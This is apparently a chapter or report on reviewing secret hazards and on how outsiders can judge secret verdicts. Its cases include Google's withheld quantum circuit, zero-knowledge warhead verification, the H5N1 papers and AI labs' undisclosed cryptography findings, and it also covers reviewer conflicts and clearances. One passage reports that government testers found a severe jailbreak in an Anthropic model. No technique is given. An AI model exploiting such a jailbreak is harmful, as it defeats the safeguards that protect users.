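| Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | 0 reported, about 6 million used |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Contest entry, adapted | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

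Gidney had agreed to the proof as a compromise with people who opposed publication, and had not expected the secret to last the year. He now thinks the approach was a mistake: "The benefits are negligible, and the costs are many." He argues that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, as the contest showed, and that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find. He adds that a violent adversary learns from the announcement whom to threaten for the details.

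In Bostrom's terms, a zero-knowledge proof withholds the data hazard but makes the idea hazard and the attention hazard worse. A rival who spends a year trying to match an unproven claim could be wasting the time, because the claim might be false, and a proof removes that doubt. One such proof also gave rivals exact targets for qubit and gate counts.

Still, this was a poor test of whether such a secret can last, because the main idea was already published. A company whose method depended on an unpublished idea might keep it secret for much longer. The two months of secrecy also protected nobody. Bischoff reports that the best quantum computers had just under 100 logical qubits in July, so nobody could have used the circuit. The early estimate gave defenders useful warning, but open publication would have also given them a circuit to examine. Trail of Bits raised the related objection that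 a zero-knowledge proof is no substitute for the way researchers normally disclose ordinary software flaws, which is to publish the details after a fixed delay so that defenders can learn from them.

### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

Arms control specialists faced a similar problem long before Google did. If two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, each will want to confirm that the other is destroying real ones. But an inspector who could examine a warhead closely might learn how to build it.

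The older solution is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that measures the object and shows the inspector only a green or red light. In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated one to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos, using a real plutonium weapon component in a closed container. The instrument checked six properties, including whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. Britain and Norway later jointly developed another.

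The instrument itself still collects the secret information. The country that owns the warhead worries that hidden electronics will store or transmit the measurements, and the inspector worries that the owner has rigged the light to turn green. Both must trust a machine that neither can freely take apart afterwards. A short list of properties is also easy to imitate, because a plain lump of the right plutonium might pass.

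In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which nobody records the secret measurements. The inspector compares each object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. A beam of neutrons passes through the object to an array of detectors, tubes of gel that form a bubble when a neutron hits them. The number of bubbles behind each part of a warhead would reveal its shape and materials, so the owner puts bubbles into the detectors beforehand, in the exact complement of the pattern a real warhead would produce.

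Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real warhead lets 1,000 neutrons register at one detector and 3,000 at another. The owner preloads the detectors with 4,000 and 2,000 bubbles, respectively. After the test, both show about 5,000, as does every other detector, whatever the warhead's design. The owner also builds natural random variation into the preloaded counts, so that the scatter is also the same everywhere. If a fake lets 1,500 neutrons register at the first detector, it shows about 5,500. The inspector would notice, because chance alone would usually shift the count by only about 70.

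The owner could try to cheat by preloading detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the owner supplies several supposedly identical preloaded sets, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. With two sets, a set made for the fake has an even chance of ending up on the real warhead, where it would give the wrong total. As with Ben and the balls, repeated tests make cheating almost certain to fail.

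Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested their idea only in computer simulations. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico carried it out with real neutrons and bubble detectors, and could tell different arrangements of metal cubes apart. But different materials can block neutrons in similar ways. Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian of MIT therefore tested another method in 2018, which uses high-energy light to identify particular isotopes. The light passes through the object and then strikes a foil whose composition only the owner knows, so the inspector can compare the scrambled signals from different objects but can't decode them. The MIT team distinguished stand-ins for a warhead from fakes in which another metal replaced some or all of the uranium.

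Neither experiment used a warhead, and no treaty has yet required inspectors to use either method. Both methods also need a genuine reference warhead, and a match cannot show that the reference is genuine. Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggested that inspectors pick the reference at random from a deployed missile, on the reasonable assumption that a country would not arm its missiles with fakes.

### From a proved statement to a danger

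An inspector who gets a perfect match learns that one object resembles another, but not how many more warheads the country has or whether dismantling this one makes anyone safer. Google's proof is similarly narrow. It establishes the size of a circuit and how well it performed, but Google's warning that a quantum computer could break a key in about nine minutes rests on further assumptions. The machine would need half a million physical qubits with an error rate of about one in a thousand, and electronics that react within 10 microseconds. It would also have to prepare half of the calculation before it received the target's public key. The proof doesn't cover these assumptions, so readers have to judge them by the arguments Babbush and colleagues gave.

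Many hazards don't allow even a narrow proof. Google could use one because a program can check whether a circuit adds points correctly, but no program can reliably check whether an altered flu virus would spread among people. A laboratory could prove that its secret genome contains a certain sequence, but that wouldn't establish how dangerous the virus is. Members of the biosecurity board had the full flu papers and still disagreed about how dangerous Fouchier's virus was.

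People who accept a proof can also disagree about what to do. Gidney put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within years at more than 10% but not more than 50%. In March he and his coauthors thought this kind of threat was serious enough to withhold the circuit, but by June he thought they should have published it.

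## How reviewers are chosen, and their conflicts of interest

Most secret hazards need human judges, and an expert generally has to pass four filters to become one.

| Filter | Question | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Does this person understand the subject? | Whoever draws up the list of candidates |
| Appointment | Does this person get a seat? | The agency head for a government panel, the holder for a private review |
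| Clearance | Can the government trust this person with secrets at this level? | The agencies that hold the secrets |
| Conflict check | Does this person have a stake in the answer? | The appointing agency's ethics officials |

JASON is unusual because its own members control appointments. On a government panel, one department often controls most of the steps in selecting members, and it may be the department whose work the panel is reviewing.

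The filters also shrink the pool of candidates quickly. Imagine that 200 people in the world understand a certain kind of attack well, and 80 of them are citizens of the country that holds the secret. If half of those 80 are willing and able to get a clearance, and a quarter of those 40 have no financial tie to the holder or its rivals, ten people are left. A selector who needs more than ten has to relax a filter, usually the conflict check, because reviewers need clearances to see the secret and expertise to assess it.

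### American law on advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most panels that include outsiders and advise the US government. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 such panels in fiscal 2023, including 264 at the health department. Each panel's membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and suited to the panel's task. Agency heads choose the members unless a statute or the president directs otherwise, and the act doesn't specify how to find candidates. A federal employee calls every meeting, approves the agenda and must attend.

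Meetings are normally open. An agency head can close one by giving reasons in writing, and protecting classified information is an accepted reason. The members' names stay public even then, so outsiders can still judge who is on the panel.

But the act does not cover committees made up entirely of federal employees, such as Homeland Security's compliance group, or groups that the executive branch doesn't manage or control. It also exempts the CIA's committees and any subcommittee that reports to a parent committee. Many of the people who review secret hazards therefore serve in groups with no legal duty to be balanced.

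The rules on conflicts come mainly from a criminal statute. Most expert members count as "special government employees", who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year. They may not take part in a matter that affects their own finances or those of a spouse or employer. An agency can waive this ban if the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict, under the Code of Federal Regulations (*5 C.F.R. Subpart C*). Members usually report their finances to the agency in confidence, though anyone can ask for a copy of a waiver.

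This system handles financial conflicts of interest much better than other kinds. A virologist whose reputation rests on a type of experiment has no financial interest in a paper defending it, and so nothing to declare. Some panels deliberately include interested parties. In October 2026 ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, advertised for members of a biodefense board in *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)* (2026). Four of the board's 13 voting seats are for the drug, biotechnology and medical device industries. Those companies would have to make the vaccines, so leaving them out would produce worse advice, but they also profit when the government buys more.

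Courts can enforce the balance rule, as a dispute over a committee that handles no secret information showed. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of the panel that recommends vaccines and appointed his own. Medical groups sued, and on March 16, 2026, a federal judge blocked 13 of the new members. The judge found that at most six of the 15 people then on the panel seemed to have meaningful experience with vaccines. He also found that Kennedy's department had spent less than four months on an appointment process that normally takes about two years.

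*US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reported on October 6 that the panel had not met since the ruling. The government argued that the order left it unable to appoint anyone safely, and the chief appeals judge doubted that the lower court had justified that part of its decision. A court that blocks a badly chosen panel can't easily supply a good one. The lower-court judge had also relied partly on the committee's written plan for achieving balance. Federal regulations stopped requiring such plans in December 2025, so future challengers may have less to compare an agency's choices with.

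### Who controls security clearances

Critics of a panel can sue over whether its membership is balanced, but a scientist who loses a clearance has much weaker rights. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that a federal employment board could not review the merits of a refusal. A 1995 executive order generally gives the person a written explanation and an appeal, though only within the executive branch.

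The best-known case is Robert Oppenheimer's. He directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War, and from 1947 to 1952 he chaired the main scientific advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear program. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the bomb anyway. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953, and its charges included his opposition to the bomb and his past association with Communists.

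A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. Its members had read FBI files that the defense never saw, and his chief lawyer, who had no clearance, had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against him, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commission then voted four to one to revoke his clearance, citing his character and associations but not the hydrogen bomb.

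The commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance the day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The physicist Isidor Rabi had pointed out at the hearing that officials had a simpler remedy: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period." Revoking the clearance also kept every other agency and committee from consulting Oppenheimer on nuclear secrets. In 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission had used a flawed process.

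In 2025 the Trump administration revoked clearances on a much larger scale. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 former officials, nearly all of whom had signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. In April he revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had vouched for the 2020 election, and ordered agencies to suspend clearances at Krebs's employer, the security company SentinelOne. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, whom she accused of politicizing or leaking intelligence. According to news reports, one was Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief data scientist and a specialist in AI and cryptography. A year later the NSA badly needed people with those skills to assess the AI companies' discoveries.

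Some of these people may have given officials reason to distrust them, and outsiders can't see the files. But several of the orders cited public statements or legal work as grounds, so a cleared expert could reasonably conclude that criticizing the government might end a career. Punishing an employer makes this worse, since a company may avoid hiring critics. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence whistleblowers, challenged the revocation of his clearance in court. A federal judge blocked it in December 2025 on the ground that the government was retaliating against him for representing its opponents, but few people have such clear evidence of the motive.

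### The biosecurity board after the flu papers

An agency can also affect a review by replacing the reviewers or by not calling a meeting. The NSABB, the board that reviewed the H5N1 flu papers in 2011 and 2012, did not meet between November 2012 and October 2014. On July 13, 2014, an NIH official told 11 of its 23 voting members by email that their service was ending. These 11 were the last of the original members from 2005.

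CIDRAP News' *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board* gives competing explanations for the departure of 11 members. The NIH called the change routine and said it had already extended the members' terms several times. David Relman, one of the 11, had "some suspicion" that members' positions had played a part, but said he had no objective evidence. Paul Keim, the former chair, who was also leaving, rejected that idea. He thought a few people should have left each year and that the NIH had let a backlog build up.

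Keim's account fits the facts better, because the departing members had all served about nine years, though their terms were meant to last four. Comparing how the departing and remaining members voted on the flu papers could test Relman's suspicion, but the board published only the vote totals.

The long silence probably weakened the board more than the removals did. Relman found it "far more upsetting" that the government had ignored the board for two years. Pandora Report's *Is the NSABB Still Relevant to Today’s Biosecurity Challenges?* (2014) adds that the NIH had removed a provision from the board's charter in April 2012, which left the board unable to review experiments like the ones on H5N1. If so, the board lost this role within weeks of its vote.

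The board has since shrunk. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* lists five of a possible 25 voting members and no meeting after November 2024. The board's charter names 21 optional fields of expertise, from plant health to export controls, which is more than five people can cover, and budgets for one-fifth of one employee's time. In 2024 the government asked the board how to reduce the risk that AI models and datasets would help someone design a pathogen, and the board has not published an answer. The charter was filed in April 2024 and expires after two years unless renewed. The 2026 research policy assigns the review of individual projects to a different body.

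### Experts with a stake

People usually learn the details of a dangerous subject by working on it, which takes grants, laboratory access and collaborators. The best-informed reviewers therefore often have money, friendships or a reputation at stake. Peter Daszak, a zoologist who led the New York nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, had this kind of conflict. He had spent years studying bat coronaviruses in China with scientists from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and his organization had passed part of a US government grant to the institute.

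In February 2020 Daszak organized a letter in *The Lancet* in which 27 scientists condemned "conspiracy theories" that the COVID-19 virus did not have a natural origin. The signers declared no competing interests. He then joined the international team that the WHO sent to Wuhan in early 2021, and chaired a *Lancet* commission's task force on the virus's origin. China had a say in the WHO team's membership. *Vanity Fair* reported that the US government had proposed three experts but none was chosen, leaving Daszak as the only member based in the United States.

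Daszak's supporters could fairly say that few people outside China knew more about the institute's research, so he knew what to ask. His critics said that if the virus had come from the laboratory, people would blame his organization for helping to fund it. The team's joint report with Chinese scientists called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general said that the team had not examined this possibility thoroughly enough.

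There is no public evidence that Daszak changed the report's conclusion. The team had 17 international members and 17 Chinese ones, and no power to audit a laboratory. But many readers distrusted the result because of him, and late disclosure increased their distrust. In June 2021 *The Lancet* published a fuller statement of his interests, and he withdrew from the commission's work on the virus's origin. The commission's chair, Jeffrey Sachs, disbanded the task force doing that work in September because other members also had ties to EcoHealth.

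Both panels could have learned what Daszak knew without giving him a vote, by questioning him as a witness, as the biosecurity board questioned Fouchier.

The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers in November 2026 also have ties to the field they assessed. They serve in a personal capacity, but CIRG lists industry affiliations for four of the 21: IBM Research, the cryptography company QEDIT, the venture capital firm a16z, and Duality Technologies, which sells encryption software. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards whose safety the group assessed. Dan Boneh of Stanford co-wrote the paper in which Babbush and colleagues withheld their quantum circuit.

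None of this shows that anyone's judgment was biased, and much of it is a reason to want these people in the group. A designer of ML-KEM is among the first people anyone would ask about an attack on it. The group is private, so the federal rules on balance and conflicts don't apply. It lists affiliations "for identification only", but not shares, consulting fees or research grants. Babbush and colleagues included a financial conflict of interest statement in their paper, and the group could publish one for each member with little effort.

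### Votes and money on drug panels

Researchers can measure how financial conflicts of interest affect votes on the panels that advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about new drugs, because the agency records members' votes and financial ties. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, studied 1,379 members over 15 years. The data included almost 16,000 votes at about 380 meetings, according to The Milbank Quarterly (2016).

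Members whose only financial ties were to the company behind the drug had about 1.5 times the usual odds of voting in its favor. Members who served on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the usual odds. For a member who would otherwise be equally likely to vote either way, this raises the chance of a favorable vote from 50% to about 60% and 83%, respectively. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias.

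Other studies have found that conflicts of interest have less effect on votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found only a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when it used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. On a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Characteristics such as a member's expertise had a stronger effect. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, described research that found little practical effect on vote outcomes. A 2006 study of 221 meetings, led by Peter Lurie of the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that excluding members with conflicts would not have changed any result.

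These findings are compatible, because a tie to one company can sway a member without swaying a committee whose members mostly have no such tie. It's also unclear how much the money changes anyone's mind, since companies tend to hire experts who already think well of their products.

The results apply only partly to secret reviews. A biased member rarely decides the vote on a large panel, but Katie Moussouris was apparently the only outside expert to read Amazon's report on Fable 5, and a sole reviewer has no colleagues to outvote any bias. Drug panels also generally meet in public, where a member who ignores the evidence risks embarrassment. A drug expert who offends a company may lose a fee, whereas a cleared reviewer who offends an agency may lose access to the whole subject. The effect could therefore be larger in secret reviews, but no one has the records to measure it.

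Pham-Kanter's distinction between reviewers with one tie and those with several is probably the most useful finding for people who set up secret reviews. It suggests that a nonprofit that tests models for four AI companies is less likely to be biased than one that depends on a single company. This is only an analogy, and a tester with several clients might still go easy on all of them.

### Choosing better reviewers

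Experts from a neighboring field have fewer ties to the people they judge. Keim made this argument in defense of the biosecurity board, and JASON's physicists and biologists often review work outside their own specialties. But insiders still brief these reviewers, and someone has to choose those insiders fairly. Osterholm complained that the board's speakers were not chosen fairly. One solution is to include insiders among the reviewers, as JASON did in 1995 when it added bomb designers to its panel on nuclear testing.

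It also helps if someone independent of the holder chooses the reviewers. After the dispute over its first team, the WHO invited applications for a permanent panel on the origins of new diseases and received more than 700. In October 2021 it published 26 proposed names and gave the public two weeks to comment. Six of the 26, however, had been on the earlier trip to Wuhan. The new process let critics object before the work began, but it could not make China share its data.

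A fixed term protects a reviewer only if the law also limits the reasons for removal. Members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, serve staggered six-year terms so that no president replaces them all at once. Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* reports that the administration dismissed all 22 members by email on April 24, 2026, without explanation. The biosecurity board's members had even less protection, because by 2014 they were serving on extensions that the NIH could end at any time.

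Publishing dissents takes little effort, and it has worked. In 2012 the biosecurity board released the minority's view of Fouchier's paper, so readers knew that six people who had seen everything thought the virus was still dangerous. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission published the transcript of Oppenheimer's hearing and the dissents within weeks, which let outsiders see how weak parts of the case were. The three Defense Intelligence Agency scientists who thought the COVID-19 virus was engineered had no such way to publish their view. A dissenter can't always explain a disagreement without revealing the secret, but readers can learn from even a vote count that the evidence left room for doubt.

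### Cleared opponents

Some courts appoint a cleared lawyer to argue against the government. Britain began doing this in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights found that a man facing deportation had no effective way to challenge secret evidence against him. The lawyer, called a "special advocate", reads the secret material and argues for the person's interests in closed hearings. After reading it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person without the court's permission.

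Special advocates have caught errors. In 2006 one who happened to be acting in two deportation cases noticed that the government had given contradictory accounts of the same false passport. Probably nobody would have noticed if each case had had a different lawyer. But advocates struggle when they can't ask the person concerned for an alibi or an innocent explanation. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively. When the government proposed in 2011 to use closed hearings in more civil cases, most special advocates opposed the plan and called the procedure inherently unfair. They have also complained that they can rarely call their own expert witnesses, which would be a serious handicap in a dispute about a virus or a cipher.

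The US surveillance court used to hear only from the government. Since 2015 the law has required it to keep a list of at least five outside advisers and to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. The court chooses the advisers, but the executive branch decides whether they get clearances. In 2015 an adviser argued that the FBI's searches of intercepted messages for information about Americans were unlawful, and the judge disagreed. When advisers raised similar objections in 2018, the court found that the FBI was not keeping adequate records of its searches. An appeals court agreed in 2019, and the government changed its procedures.

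The advisers are less useful for catching factual errors. The court appointed none when the FBI applied four times in 2016 and 2017 to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. An adviser who saw only the applications would probably have missed most of them, because the contradicting evidence was in the FBI's files.

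No panel described here for judging dangerous research has had an opponent with a security clearance and the right to see the underlying files. In March 2012, the biosecurity board's members had to take the intelligence briefing on faith. A skeptic with a higher clearance could have read the supporting evidence and told them whether it justified the briefers' conclusions.

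## What the public can check without seeing the secret

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asked how a layperson who can't judge a subject can still choose sensibly between two experts who disagree about it. He listed five kinds of evidence that might help:

- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each one
- what people who know the field think of them, including their formal qualifications
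- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman was mostly thinking of open disputes. People judging a secret review are usually worse off, because they may hear a single verdict with no supporting argument. But secrecy weakens some of this evidence much more than the rest.

### Which evidence survives secrecy

Of the evidence the public can use to judge experts, secrecy weakens their arguments the most. Goldman thought that even in open disputes, laypeople often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but they can still watch the debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. This test can mislead people about a secret review, because an expert who doesn't reply may have promised not to. Members of the biosecurity board stayed silent while outsiders made mistakes about the flu papers, and it would have been wrong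 to conclude that the board had lost the debate.

Agreement helps only if the experts could have disagreed. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. He then proved a more general result. If expert X believes a claim *H*, expert Y's agreement adds support only when Y is more likely to agree with X if *H* is true than if it is false:

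P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is false)

A second reviewer doesn't have to start from scratch. Reading the first reviewer's reasons and looking hard for a flaw adds something, provided the second reviewer would have had a fair chance of finding a flaw if one existed.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people could assume experts were independent unless they had reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often get their opinions from the same third person. His objection is even stronger for secrets, since the few people who know one have often learned it from the same holder. After the encryption warning of December 2, 2026, companies including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft issued a joint statement. Tangermann (2026) noticed in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption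 Protocols* that it closely echoed the NSA's wording. The statement is good evidence that the companies support the NSA's advice, but it gives readers almost no further information about the weakness.

Reviewers' qualifications and interests are the easiest things for the public to check, because the holder of a secret can publish a reviewer's name, career and sources of income without describing the hazard. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may exist because companies sponsor studies of drugs they expect to do well, but it would still be foolish to ignore who paid. Outsiders have more trouble detecting a bias that a whole field shares, because everyone qualified to point it out has it too.

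Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. Only a specialist can predict today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check the prediction by looking up. A layperson can therefore confirm expertise without having it. The public can rarely check secret verdicts this way. JASON's study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam took 36 years to become public.

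Using these tests well takes some expertise, and Watson (2025) is among those who question how well laypeople can evaluate experts. A layperson may not know, for example, whether four weeks is long enough to test an AI model. But a specialist who has never seen the secret can still tell a reporter that four weeks is too short.

### How much a reassuring verdict is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks a secret hazard has a 20% chance of being serious, and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time examines it and reports that it is not serious.

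Now imagine 1,000 such hazards, of which 200 are serious and 800 are not. The reviewer wrongly clears 20 of the serious ones and correctly clears 720 of the others. The chance that a cleared hazard is serious is therefore:

20 ÷ (20 + 720) = 2.7%

The same reviewer raises the alarm about the other 180 serious hazards and, mistakenly, about 80 harmless ones. If the holder turns half of these alarms into public reassurances, it adds 90 serious hazards and 40 harmless ones to the cleared group. The chance is then much higher:

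(20 + 90) ÷ (20 + 90 + 720 + 40) = 12.6%

The table gives the results for these and three other situations.

| Situation | Serious hazards cleared, of 200 | Harmless hazards cleared, of 800 | Chance that a cleared hazard is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, honestly reported | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| The holder turns half of all alarms into reassurances | 110 | 760 | 12.6% |
| The holder picks only reviewers who always reassure | 200 | 800 | 20% |
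| Two independent reviewers both reassure | 2 | 648 | 0.3% |
| A second reviewer repeats the first | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |

In the third situation, every reviewer may be sincere, but the verdict is worthless because nobody who might have raised concerns was chosen.

These figures are correct only if the reviewer is equally accurate about serious and harmless hazards, has seen enough to judge, and answers the question the public cares about. They also require the two reviewers to make unrelated mistakes, which is rarely quite true of people with the same training. If the second reviewer repeats the first reviewer's answer half the time and otherwise judges independently, two reassurances leave a 1.6% chance of serious danger rather than 0.3%.

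The outsider also has to know how the holder behaves. Someone who sees a 50% chance that the holder is honest and a 50% chance that it reports half of its alarms as reassurances should put the danger at about 8% after one reassurance.

Alarms from this dishonest holder are as informative as alarms from an honest one. It lets through 90 alarms about serious hazards and 40 about harmless ones, so a hazard with a published alarm is serious 69% of the time in either case. Bad news that a holder publishes against its own interest therefore deserves full weight. But some holders gain from alarm, such as an agency that wants money for a new program, and their alarms need the discount instead.

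### Six checks

Outsiders can't measure how often a holder changes verdicts or picks tame reviewers, but they can look for signs of it:

1. Who chose the reviewers, and could someone likely to object have been among them?
2. What did the reviewers see, for how long and with which tools?
3. Could they publish a dissent?
4. Do the holder's costly actions match its words?
5. Will a dated commitment or release date let others test the verdict later?
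6. Have earlier verdicts from the same people held up?

A holder can answer the first three questions in a page without disclosing the dangerous details. Access deserves particular attention. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said it had learned from working with government testers that deeper access could help them find more sophisticated vulnerabilities. One of the jailbreaks they found was so severe that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. Testers with shallow access would have missed such problems, and their reassuring report would have read much like one based on deeper access.

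An action is good evidence that a secret's holder believes its own claims if the action would otherwise waste money. Alspach (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*, took the two companies' plan to upgrade their own encryption sooner as a sign of how serious the risk might be. The plan is only a promise so far, but outsiders will be able to check part of it, because anyone who connects to a company's website can see which encryption it offers, though not what its internal systems use. The NSA's behavior also fits the published verdict on the lattice papers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, noted that the agency had announced no plan to drop ML-KEM from its own upgrade.

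AI companies' general warnings are harder to read this way. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some model work after finding that its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Delay hurts a company with a close rival, so the pause made the warning more believable. Two months earlier, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* had pointed out that both companies published warnings, released their most powerful models yet and filed to go public within about two weeks. The companies gave up little by issuing these warnings, so outsiders should give them less weight. The warnings may still have been sincere, since a company might think its rivals would build the same thing anyway.

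If a holder releases only the old verdicts that turned out well, its reviewers will look better than they are. To judge the reviewers' track record, outsiders need to know how many verdicts there were in total.

### Dated commitments and release dates

Holders of secret information can make a verdict testable later without revealing anything now. In 1676 the scientist Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a string of letters in alphabetical order. Two years later he published the Latin sentence they came from, which showed that he had known the law in 1676.

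The modern method uses a hash function, a program that turns any document into a short digital fingerprint. Changing one letter of the document produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can practically recover the document from its fingerprint or find another document that matches. A company that had found a weakness in encryption could write down which algorithm the weakness affects, how many steps an attack takes, and what the company told the government and when. It would publish only the document's fingerprint. When it released the document years later, anyone could recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the company hadn't changed a word.

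If the document were a single sentence naming one of the few widely used algorithms, an attacker could fingerprint every likely version and see which matched. Adding a long random number to the document prevents this. A dishonest holder could also publish fingerprints of ten contradictory verdicts and later reveal only the correct one, so holders have to declare every commitment they make. A fingerprint shows that a document existed by a certain date, but not that anything in it is true.

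A fingerprint also doesn't force the holder to release anything, so the holder should name a release date, or an event such as the end of a planned upgrade. It may have a good reason to miss the date, but everyone will at least see that it did.

Anthropic and OpenAI included neither a fingerprint nor a release date in their joint statement of December 5. Johnson observed that outsiders still could not tell whether the weaknesses break the algorithms completely or only undermine some of the assumptions behind them. The companies could have committed to that kind of fact.

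The verdict also has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. The agencies' claim that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" is hard to test because they gave no period for "immediate" and no number for "widespread". CIRG, the review group that assessed the lattice papers, was more specific. It stated that the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, and expected improvements "in the near future". Cryptographers can check whether a later version outperforms the earlier attacks, though a date would have made the prediction easier to test.

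### Does openness make people trustworthy?

The philosopher Onora O’Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argued that deception damages trust but secrecy often doesn't. For example, patients trust doctors who keep their records confidential. Demands for openness can increase deception, because people who know the public will read their words may write something bland or evasive. They can also produce more information than anyone has time to sort. O’Neill preferred that institutions account for themselves to independent people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it, as a good intermediary would.

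The earlier arithmetic supports O'Neill's distinction. Suppose the holder suppresses half of all alarms instead of turning them into reassurances. A published reassurance then still lowers the chance of serious danger to 2.7%, as it would with an honest holder. Reviewed hazards with no published result are serious 69% of the time, so a missing result is a warning, but only to people who know that a review took place.

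The public also has to know that the holder is withholding warnings and not altering them, which requires some openness. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a similar reply to O'Neill in *Transparency is Surveillance*. Nguyen accepts most of O'Neill's argument and adds that experts under public scrutiny may do only what they can justify to non-experts. The website Charity Navigator, for instance, long rated charities largely by how little they spent on overhead, and some charities cut staff they needed to work well. Nguyen still thinks openness is necessary, because experts whom nobody watches can be careless, biased or corrupt, and people often have good reason to distrust them.

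Nguyen also distinguishes information that lets outsiders assess someone's work from information that lets them reuse it. The dangerous part of a secret hazard is the reusable information, such as a gene sequence or a method of attack. The reviewers' names, the hours they spent and their vote totals help outsiders assess the review but would be of very little use to an attacker. Much of the secrecy around reviews therefore protects the holder of the secret more than the public.

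Publishing such facts is only a start. In *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, Metzen distinguishes disclosing information from making it accessible to the public and from giving people a way to criticize it, and argues that each can backfire. When the WHO published the proposed members of its panel on disease origins, it also invited comments, which gave critics a way to respond.

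O'Neill wanted people to trace claims to their sources. Readers could do this with the encryption warning, and they would have found that the officials and companies had claimed much less than two articles about it suggested. According to Tangermann's headline, the NSA said that AI companies had broken major protocols, but the agency had written of discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days after that article, Johnson concluded from the companies' statement that their technology did not seem close to completely breaking any modern encryption, but the companies had said only that there was no immediate threat to the public.

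### The checks applied

In the table, a dash means that the public record shows no costly action that would help an outsider judge the verdict.

| Case | Who chose the reviewers | What they saw | Dissent | Costly action | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 flu papers, 2012 | Health department | Full papers, but only a summary of the intelligence | Minority view published | Researchers paused work for about a year | Both papers are public |
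| Enhanced flu projects, 2018 | Health department | Risk analysis and safety plan | None published | — | Risk reviews are still secret |
| Homeland Security biodefense | The department itself | Summaries, checklists and some briefings | None published | — | Findings stay internal |
| Plutonium pits, 2006 | JASON | Laboratories' data and calculations | None published | NNSA still planned new pit factories | Possible as pits age |
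| Phone records program, 2011 | Voters and party leaders | Classified description | Warning without details | — | A leak confirmed the warning in 2013 |
| COVID-19 origin | Intelligence agencies | Intelligence, without China's full records | Published between agencies, not within them | — | Probably needs China's records |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | US and British governments | The model, for a limited time | Each institute's results published | — | Anyone could test the released model |
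| Lattice papers, 2026 | Cryptographers, though Anthropic chose whom to show early | Results about to be published | None published | NSA is still adopting ML-KEM | Papers and proofs are public |
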